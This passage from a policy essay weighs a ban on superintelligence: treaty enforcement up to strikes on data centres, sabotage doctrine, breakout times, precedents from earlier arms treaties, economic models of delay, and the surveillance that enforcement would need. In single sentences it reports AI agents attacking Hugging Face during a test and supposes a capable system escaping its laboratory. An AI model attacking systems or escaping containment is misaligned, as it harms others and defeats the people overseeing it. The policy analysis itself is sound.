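Severe penalties can also discourage honesty. The bill punishes recklessness, so a company that finds its new model has crossed the line might delete the test results. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a better rule. A government that discovers an illegal training run must stop and report it, and the run may resume only with the treaty agency's approval. Scher and colleagues would also give researchers a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. Congress could adopt the same idea by reducing penalties for companies that report themselves promptly.

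Researchers could also move to a country without a ban. MIRI's treaty would require every member to punish forbidden research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court would be the natural place to try such a crime, but neither the United States nor China is a member.

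### From complaint to airstrike

The MIRI treaty and the book's draft share most of their text on enforcement. Against a government, the steps are roughly these:

1. A member complains. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the government must open the site within 24 hours.
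3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the government give up chips, or call for sanctions.
4. Members restrict trade and assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, members take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying data centres.

Members would also refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the treaty. These export controls can limit what outsiders build even before anyone breaks a rule. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest competitor would catch up with them in a couple of years. A chip embargo could lengthen that period, though smuggling would weaken the embargo.

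Economic sanctions are slower and less reliable. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the standard study by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, counts at least partial success in about a third of cases. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 of the successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Sanctions that do contribute to a settlement can take years to do so. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran agreed to strict limits in 2015.

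The two drafts differ in who judges a violation. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The book's draft has a council of 15 that decides by majority, with no vetoes, so it could condemn a superpower, though a superpower would be less likely to sign. Under either draft, a single member may use force without asking the council, which only reviews the action afterwards. In MIRI's version, the attacking country might hold a veto over that review.

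Force may also come sooner than the phrase "last resort" implies. Both drafts let members skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A government could read these clauses as permission to bomb a data centre because it was training a model like GPT-4, although the attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. A drafter could reduce this risk by setting a much higher threshold for force than for sanctions.

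The legal basis for such attacks is weak. Both drafts cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen, but it is much harder to justify attacking a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind countries outside the treaty. Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter also override those in any other treaty.

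### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons an agreement would need to build the prohibited system. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. American officials said the 2015 deal with Iran would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. A coalition can try diplomacy and then sanctions if breakout takes years, but only sabotage or force would be quick enough if it takes weeks.

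Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that leaving chips in place makes breakout too quick, because a state could expel the inspectors and begin training with the chips it already had. The table shows how long training alone would take if each H100 performed 10^15 useful operations a second and all the chips worked on one run. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need, so the three computation totals are only illustrations. The middle one equals Aguirre's proposed cap.

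| H100-equivalents under the state's control | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations | 10^28 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

Suppose a state has a million chips and needs 10^28 operations. If it expels the inspectors, everyone knows on the first day and has about four months to respond. The complaint and inspection procedure could take six days, plus the time the council needs to decide. That would leave less than four months for sanctions to change the mind of a government that had already chosen to break the treaty. If the chips were instead at a hidden site and an informant revealed them after three months, the coalition would have less than a month left.

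The real time could be much longer, because the state would also have to work out how to build a superintelligence, and its researchers would be out of practice after a long halt. The time could also be shorter if the state had secretly developed better algorithms or used existing models to do the research. Nobody can estimate these effects well, so a coalition would probably have to act on the pessimistic figure, which makes early use of force more likely.

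Governments can lengthen breakout time before anyone cheats. Scher and colleagues think that if governments scrapped existing chips and their supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give sanctions time to work, but it would also end most current AI services. They also mention less disruptive options, such as giving the United States and China each a switch that permanently disables the other's large clusters, or making chips stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Countries could also put their main data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

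The treaty includes none of these. It only requires a country that withdraws to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during the notice period. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to comply. Mutual switches look more promising, because they would make the response fast and nearly certain without killing anyone. Engineers would first have to build a switch that the chips' owner could not remove and a hacker could not trigger. Each government would also have to accept that its rival could shut down part of its economy in an unrelated crisis.

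The simplest response to a breakout is to start training again. In the two-country example, the threat of an immediate return to racing was enough to keep both sides to the halt. But carrying out the threat ends the halt. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

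### Using force against a nuclear power

If the violator is the United States, China or Russia, the final step in both drafts means attacking a country that can destroy the attacker's cities. Opponents can reasonably object that the policy would then risk causing a catastrophe of its own.

Scher and colleagues reply that open threats deter better than vague ones, and that their text limits what an attacker may do. Members may not use a Protective Action to seize territory or change a regime, and they must publish what they are targeting and what would make them stop. Scher and colleagues also expect leaders who understand superintelligence to leave it alone, so members would seldom have to carry out the threat. This reply is least convincing in the most important case, a government that wrongly believes superintelligence would benefit it. They want force available against such a government,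 but it would see a strike as an attempt to rob it of a decisive advantage and might well retaliate.

A better reply is that the danger of war exists even without a treaty, because a government that fears a rival's AI project may attack it anyway. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, built on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which describes a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no state would make an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, through strikes on data centres. The paper argues that the great powers are already roughly in this position, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building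 data centres away from cities.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and still retaliate from submarines. Under MAIM, a state has to find a rival's project, judge how close it is to success and disable it in time. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI was more sympathetic to MAIM but thought it needed clearer red lines, set well before the dangerous capability appears. Without them, one government might attack over a routine training run while another waited too long.

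Sabotage may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Large training runs survive frequent hardware faults, so an attacker would have to cause damage that engineers couldn't fix by restarting from a saved copy. Missiles could destroy the chips, but a company can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. The threat would also encourage states to bury their data centres or spread them out, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that companies guard their secrets poorly and that an attacker only has to keep a project behind, not end it. This reply is plausible while frontier training needs huge, visible sites, but much less so if better algorithms could produce an advance on existing chips within weeks.

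Even people who agree about all the probabilities could disagree about a particular strike. Suppose a rival's project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and a strike has an even chance of stopping it, so the strike would reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points. If nuclear war were just as bad as extinction, the strike would be worthwhile only if it had less than a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. Someone who thought extinction was ten times worse, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, could accept a nearly 50% chance of war. Both of these limits would be lower if the strike only delayed the project.

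A drafter who finds those odds unacceptable could authorise force only against small states and private groups. To restrain nuclear powers, the treaty would rely on inspections, mutual switches and the threat of resuming development. This would make the treaty less dangerous, but the states most able to build superintelligence would face the weakest punishment.

### The record of earlier treaties

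The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost as soon as it signed it in 1972. Its secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's real scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia faced no serious penalty.

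A large AI project should be easier to find than a secret biological weapons program, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and laboratories can make such weapons with ordinary-looking equipment. Still, the huge Soviet program stayed largely hidden for 17 years, which is a warning about relying on informants. The temptation to cheat may also be greater with AI. The United States had already given up biological weapons because it thought they had limited military use, whereas many officials expect advanced AI to decide who leads the world.

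The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspectors, but it fared little better. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and withdrew in 2019 after diplomacy failed. In both cases a nuclear power cheated or was accused of cheating, and nobody could force it to comply.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number down, but notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb without joining, and North Korea after leaving. The world can tolerate these four exceptions because other countries can deter them from using their weapons, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single exception to a ban could cause human extinction.

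Nuclear inspectors can look for radioactive material, and American security guarantees gave allies a reason not to build their own bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. An AI treaty would require more of the strongest states, since they would have to stop too. But they would be giving up something nobody has built yet, which is usually easier than giving up a working weapon.

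Supporters of enforcement often point to Iraq and Iran. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to begin a covert weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's illegal weapons, and the United States and Britain bombed the country in 1998 when it stopped cooperating. Scher and colleagues recount that other states used sanctions against Iran, as well as the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. These cases show that states will use sabotage and force to stop a weapons programme, but neither Iraq nor Iran could respond with nuclear weapons. North Korea has nuclear weapons and has kept them despite UN sanctions that began after its first test in 2006.

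No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and could make a violator look innocent, and the accused might demand an inspection of the accuser in return. Even when investigators found that Syria had kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, members relied on other kinds of investigation and suspended its voting rights in 2021. The convention did succeed in getting its members to destroy all their declared stockpiles by 2023. But those weapons were of little use to modern armies, while AI chips are among the most valuable goods in the world.

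MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year would matter little if governments were afraid to request one. The treaty could have its governing body inspect several sites in each large country every year, chosen at random or because of suspicion. Governments would get used to these inspections and stop seeing them as accusations.

Human reproductive cloning is the most hopeful precedent. No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, even though the UN's 2005 declaration against cloning is not binding and the United States has no federal ban. Technical difficulty is probably not the only obstacle, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. A cloning ban should also be harder to enforce than limits on AI, because a cloner would need a fertility laboratory rather than thousands of rare chips. But cloning a person offers little profit or military power and would ruin most scientists'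 careers, whereas AI companies attract money and prestige by moving closer to superintelligence.

One person can defy such a norm, as a case from gene editing shows. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although scientists widely agreed that nobody should try this yet. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. The sentence may have discouraged imitators, but it came a year after the twins were born.

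## Counting what science and medicine would lose

Even if everybody obeyed a ban on superintelligence, people could die of diseases that it would have cured. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure cancer, heart disease and ageing, a ten-year halt would lead to some 620 million deaths, roughly eight times as many as the Second World War. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

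### The price of one year

Suppose launching superintelligence might kill everyone but would otherwise end all deaths. If the launch is delayed by a year, 0.75% of people die in the meantime. For the delay to save as many lives on average as are lost during it, it has to reduce the chance of killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%.

This calculation also limits the length of a halt, because a halt can't remove more risk than there was to begin with. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, could justify a halt of less than seven years, even if researchers had eliminated the risk by the end. At 16%, the survey's mean, the limit is about 22 years. Scher and colleagues think alignment may take decades, so justifying their plan requires either a higher estimate of the risk or some reason beyond the lives of people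 now alive.

The less superintelligence would do for medicine, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify delaying it. If it prevented only a third of deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by just 0.25 percentage points. A slow roll-out matters less than it might seem, because even if every cure took ten years to reach patients, building the AI a year later would still delay every cure by a year.

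Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the break-even figure further, since most people who die in a given year are old. If the cures gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took an average of 40 years from each person, the figure would be below 0.2 points. But if the cures let people live for centuries, anyone who died during the delay would lose those centuries, as everyone would in an extinction, and the figure would return to about 0.75 points.

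### Bostrom's models

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He estimates the average person's remaining life by subtracting the median age (a little over 30) from global life expectancy (73), which he rounds to 40 years. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for x as high as 97%.

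The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 67%. The model compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, so it is useful for judging a permanent ban but much less useful for judging a temporary one.

In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. People keep dying of ordinary causes during the wait. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a launch, and r is the rate at which the risk declines.

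Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. With an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The best wait is about nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and less than two years if it falls by 90% a year, because the safety work is soon done.

Bostrom then adds more assumptions. Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, lengthens the best wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. Assuming that life would be better after a launch shortens the wait. The wait gets longer again if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, because people are then less willing to risk the years they already have. His formulas give the waits below when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row down to the fourth adds an assumption to the row above.

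| Assumptions | Best wait if initial risk is 20% | Best wait if initial risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Plus a 3% annual discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra life | 1 year | 8.4 years |
| Safety progress only, with the actual death rate | 11 years | 20 years |

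The last row changes the assumption that matters most. To get 40 years of remaining life from a constant death rate, Bostrom must set it at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. This is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year, because real deaths come mostly late in life. At the actual rate, far fewer people would die during a delay. The figures in the last row are somewhat too high, since today's population would die faster as it aged. They still suggest that, for someone who counts only existing people, a halt of several years or more could be worthwhile at a 20% risk. At a 5% risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best choice would still be to launch immediately.

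An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. A ten-year halt harms an 80-year-old far more than a child, and Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore wait less. Bostrom rejects the view that someone who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

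### When to pause, and how pauses go wrong

Safety research probably doesn't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they can study AGI itself, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In his model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after AGI becomes possible and before anyone deploys it widely. It can even be worth reaching AGI sooner so that the rapid progress starts sooner.

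Bostrom adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The launch date then depends on the results instead of being fixed, which shortens the wait for systems that keep passing and lengthens it for those that keep failing. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. He notes they are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

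A late pause is risky because a company would already have the dangerous system. In Bostrom's models, AI causes a catastrophe only when someone launches it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any launch, and a much more capable system might escape the laboratory while researchers studied it. So Scher and colleagues want to stop development well before any company has such a system.

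*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that includes the danger of the development period. A company runs some risk every month that it operates a capable AI model, and a further risk whenever it makes a stronger one. The company pauses early, once AI can fully automate software engineering, and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule about a year late. Because its stock of chips has kept growing, the schedule now takes up a smaller share of them, and the company can keep using the rest for safety research.

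In Gan's main example, this policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and the policy fails to meet its safety limit if safety research is much less productive than the example assumes. Still, the result shows that a one-year delay could be well worth the loss for someone who starts out very worried about catastrophe.

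Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause that came too early might look pointless and discredit later ones. An exemption for national security could push AI into military projects with less oversight, and a ban that some countries ignored would leave the work to the least cooperative countries. Enforcement might require a powerful control apparatus. An overhang of advances built up during the pause could make the restart more dangerous, and a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing it.

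The danger depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using up its own lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though the lead may be only a few months. An international prohibition could avoid the military exemption, but he thinks it is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

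Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, and careful drafting can make some of them less likely. For example, ControlAI's British draft binds the government as well as companies, and a published test for ending a pause would make it harder for the pause to continue indefinitely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Reaching AGI sooner does come out better in several of the models, but Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

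### Future generations, consent and doubtful cures

The 2026 paper deliberately counts only people alive now. Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counted everyone who might ever live. Because galaxies last for billions of years, the loss from a delay of a few decades is tiny compared with the loss of the whole future. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

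Few governments reason on that scale, but even a moderate concern for the future changes the result. Suppose someone thinks that losing all future generations would be nine times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Extinction is then ten times as bad as those deaths alone, and a year's delay has to cut the risk by only 0.075 percentage points to be worthwhile. Legislators who agree about the danger and the medical benefits can therefore still disagree about a halt if they value future generations differently.

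Another reply is that a company that launched superintelligence would accept the risk on behalf of everyone, including healthy children, without their consent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery, which may be wise for a patient who would otherwise die, but that patient accepts the risk personally. The economist Charles Jones points out in an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that people who build AI may be unusually willing to gamble. Opponents of a ban can answer that it also imposes a choice on dying people who would gladly take the risk. Since nobody can ask everyone's permission, the practical question is who should decide, and an elected legislature has a better claim than a company's board.

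The promised gain in lifespan is also doubtful. It requires superintelligence to be able to stop ageing, and whoever controls it to share the treatment with everyone. But lowering the odds of this changes Bostrom's first result surprisingly little. Suppose a successful launch has a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise adds only 20. The average is then 194 years, and the tolerable risk is still 79%, because the small chance of a very long life accounts for most of the average.

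There is reason to distrust average life expectancy as the only test. By that test, killing 96 of every 100 people so that the other four could live for 1,400 years would be an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Almost everyone would reject that trade. Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise even at a 97% risk, not that such a risk is acceptable, and his later models give less weight to very long lives.

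### Growth against extinction risk

Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% risk of extinction for every year of use. How long society should use it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure with the coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth the same. When γ is 2 or more, extra income soon adds so little that even infinite wealth would make life only somewhat better.

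Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times the average person's yearly consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer and have more to lose. In the model, society should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this case.

With γ at 1, society should stop after 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years and a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point is a multiple of 5, which is below today's multiple of 6, so society should never start.

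Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Same growth, and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

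With γ at 2 or 3, better medicine raises the acceptable extinction risk far more than greater wealth does. At 2, infinite wealth raises the limit only from 4.9% to 7.1%, but halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain from living longer doesn't shrink as people get richer. If less dangerous AI could provide most of the medicine, the case for superintelligence would rest mainly on wealth, which justifies a much smaller risk.

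Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit. With γ at 2 and very little discounting, the limit for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

Other economists' assumptions give very different answers. In an example with growth of 30% a year and a γ of 1.5, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than about 0.0028%. Jones's limit for 10% growth is over a thousand times higher, even though he uses a γ of 2 and greater risk aversion normally lowers the limit. Neither figure is a settled economic limit on acceptable risk. Jones acknowledges that his models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which a temporary halt would provide.

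### Whether narrow AI would keep the benefits

Many supporters of prevention expect narrow AI, built for one kind of task, to provide most of the benefits. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people could get almost everything they want from "Tool AI" that stays under human control. He would give medical researchers powerful tools instead of replacing them with a data centre full of digital geniuses. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but writes that if humanity waits until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. That holds only if the wait is short, since more than a billion people would die during a 20-year halt.

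Three recent achievements show how much depends on what a system is built from. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The model is narrow in every sense, and weather models need fairly little computation. DeepMind trained GraphCast, an earlier weather model, in about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips, using at most about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fiftieth of MIRI's limit.

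Microsoft's MAI-DxO system diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, against 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. The cases were simulations, so these figures do not measure how many lives it would save. MAI-DxO does a narrow job, but the version Microsoft presented in 2025 was software that directed general-purpose language models. It worked best with o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models.

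The third achievement is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's general-purpose model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). No specialised theorem prover had found a proof, though one might have eventually.

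| System | MIRI draft treaty | Sanders-Casar bill | Aguirre's caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane model | Survives, though new versions may need approval | Survives | Survives |
| MAI-DxO | Survives on existing models, but nobody could train better ones for it | Doubtful, because the models underneath may have precursor traits | Survives, probably with a licence |
| Claude, as used for the proof | Nobody could have trained it under the treaty; an existing copy would face limits on its use | Very probably banned | Survives if its training stayed below 10^27 operations |

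Narrow AI could preserve most of the benefit in fields such as weather forecasting, where specialised models are already in use. It would preserve less in diagnosis, which has improved along with general models. Open-ended research is most at risk, because a model that can carry out long, original work in mathematics can probably also invent better algorithms for AI. A ban strict enough to stop automated AI research would probably also stop some automated science.

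An exemption for narrow AI also needs careful wording. If it covered any AI "for medical use", a company could train a powerful general model and sell it to hospitals. A safer exemption would depend on what the system can do. A system might qualify if its developer trained it mainly on data from one field and it performed poorly at programming and AI research.

Some narrow systems are themselves dangerous. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that their drug-design software proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX, once they set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. The Sanders-Casar bill lists helping to design chemical weapons as a precursor trait, so it might ban software like this even though it is clearly not a superintelligence. A drafter who wants to protect drug discovery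 should address chemical weapons design in a separate rule.

How much medicine would lose also depends on what is slowing it down. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. These findings rest on scientists' own reports about their work. Google also sells AI, although the finding about backlogs does little to promote it.

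If scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test, a better source of them would save few lives until laboratories and clinical trials could keep pace. Bostrom agrees that AI just short of AGI would probably not reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most patients. Superintelligence might speed this up by predicting the results of many experiments or running robotic laboratories around the clock, but no current evidence shows how much time this would save.

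A government that halted superintelligence could reduce the loss to science and medicine by funding more laboratories and trials. Progress against ageing would help the most. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that medicine, without AGI, will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying during the wait than they now face over ten years.

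### The cost to investors and the economy

Investors would also lose money, some of it borrowed. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds this year. According to the Bank, share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect, so a sudden ban could hurt lenders and pension funds outside the AI industry. The losses would be smaller if existing models stayed legal, because companies could keep using their chips to serve customers. Advance notice would also soften the shock, but it would give companies time to rush through one last training run.

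American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Jones (2025) starts from this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI's risks is justified in most of his scenarios, even without counting future generations. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it.

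Jones was asking about safety spending, but the same method works for a ban. If a ban lowered American output by 2% for ten years, it would cost about $17,000 a person. That would be worth it if the ban cut the risk of extinction by 0.17 percentage points. This estimate leaves out any extra growth that superintelligence might have brought. Still, 0.17 points is far less than the 7.5 points that a ten-year halt would need to make up for the deaths, if superintelligence could have prevented them all.

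## Protecting privacy, free speech and the balance of power

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, governments would need powers to inspect computers, watch researchers and perhaps censor scientific papers. Some people who accept that superintelligence is dangerous still oppose a ban because they fear those powers more. Limits on chips raise fewer of these worries than limits on research, because chip inspectors mostly monitor buildings rather than people.

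### Who inspectors would watch

Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures for checking a research ban or making it easier to check. Eight would help find covert projects. Twelve apply to organisations that declare related work, such as today's AI companies, and five apply to chips that inspectors have already located. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

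The table sorts the measures by how far they intrude on individuals. Those in the "low" column rely on volunteers or deal with products. Those in the middle column let inspectors see what an organisation is doing, and those in the right column involve searching, testing or watching particular people, or reading what they write.

| Group | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | Whistleblower rewards and protection; public orders from leaders to comply | Interviews with researchers and officials | Spying on known targets; spying to find unknown ones; search warrants; polygraphs; stings |
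| Declared organisations | Checks at chip factories; signed statements of compliance; briefings for researchers; tests for unexplained gains in AI ability | AI review of code; resident auditors; checks on chip-design software; registration of research plans; review before publication; record-keeping | Monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces without personal devices |
| Located chips | None | Review of training methods; review of training data; monitoring of workloads; allowing only approved models | Scanning what users and models write |
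| Non-proliferation | Preventing models that can automate AI research; stopping such models from spreading; guarding algorithms and data | None | None |

Whistleblower rewards are the least intrusive way to find a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft treaty would also offer informants and their families asylum, and would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from reporting violations.

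Interviews would be more intrusive than they sound, because under the draft American and Chinese officials would conduct them. An American researcher might have to answer a Chinese official's questions, although the researcher's own government could supervise. Monitoring software goes further by recording what people do on their work devices. Many companies already use it, but Scher notes that putting outside inspectors in charge of it would be new. In a sting, an undercover officer might offer a researcher a job on a fake secret project.

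Polygraphs would harm many innocent people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. Probably at least 10,000 researchers matter to frontier AI.

Scher ranks the measures within each group by a rough judgement of costs and benefits. For covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first and polygraphs and stings last. Among the twelve measures for declared organisations, he ranks monitoring software third and secure workplaces last. A drafter could therefore leave out polygraphs, stings and secure workplaces and lose relatively little, but monitoring software is a harder choice because of its high ranking.

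The number of people inspectors would watch depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that, besides the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A programme that covered only the leading companies' technical staff would be limited, but extending it to everyone with basic technical knowledge would make it mass surveillance. The draft treaty lets its technical body change the definition of restricted research, so the number of people watched could grow without a new vote in any parliament.

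Scanning what models write would affect everyone who uses an AI service, a far larger group than researchers. AI companies already scan conversations for some forbidden uses. Under a treaty, they would also have to prove to foreign inspectors that they scanned everything, including users' questions about their health or marriages.

### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

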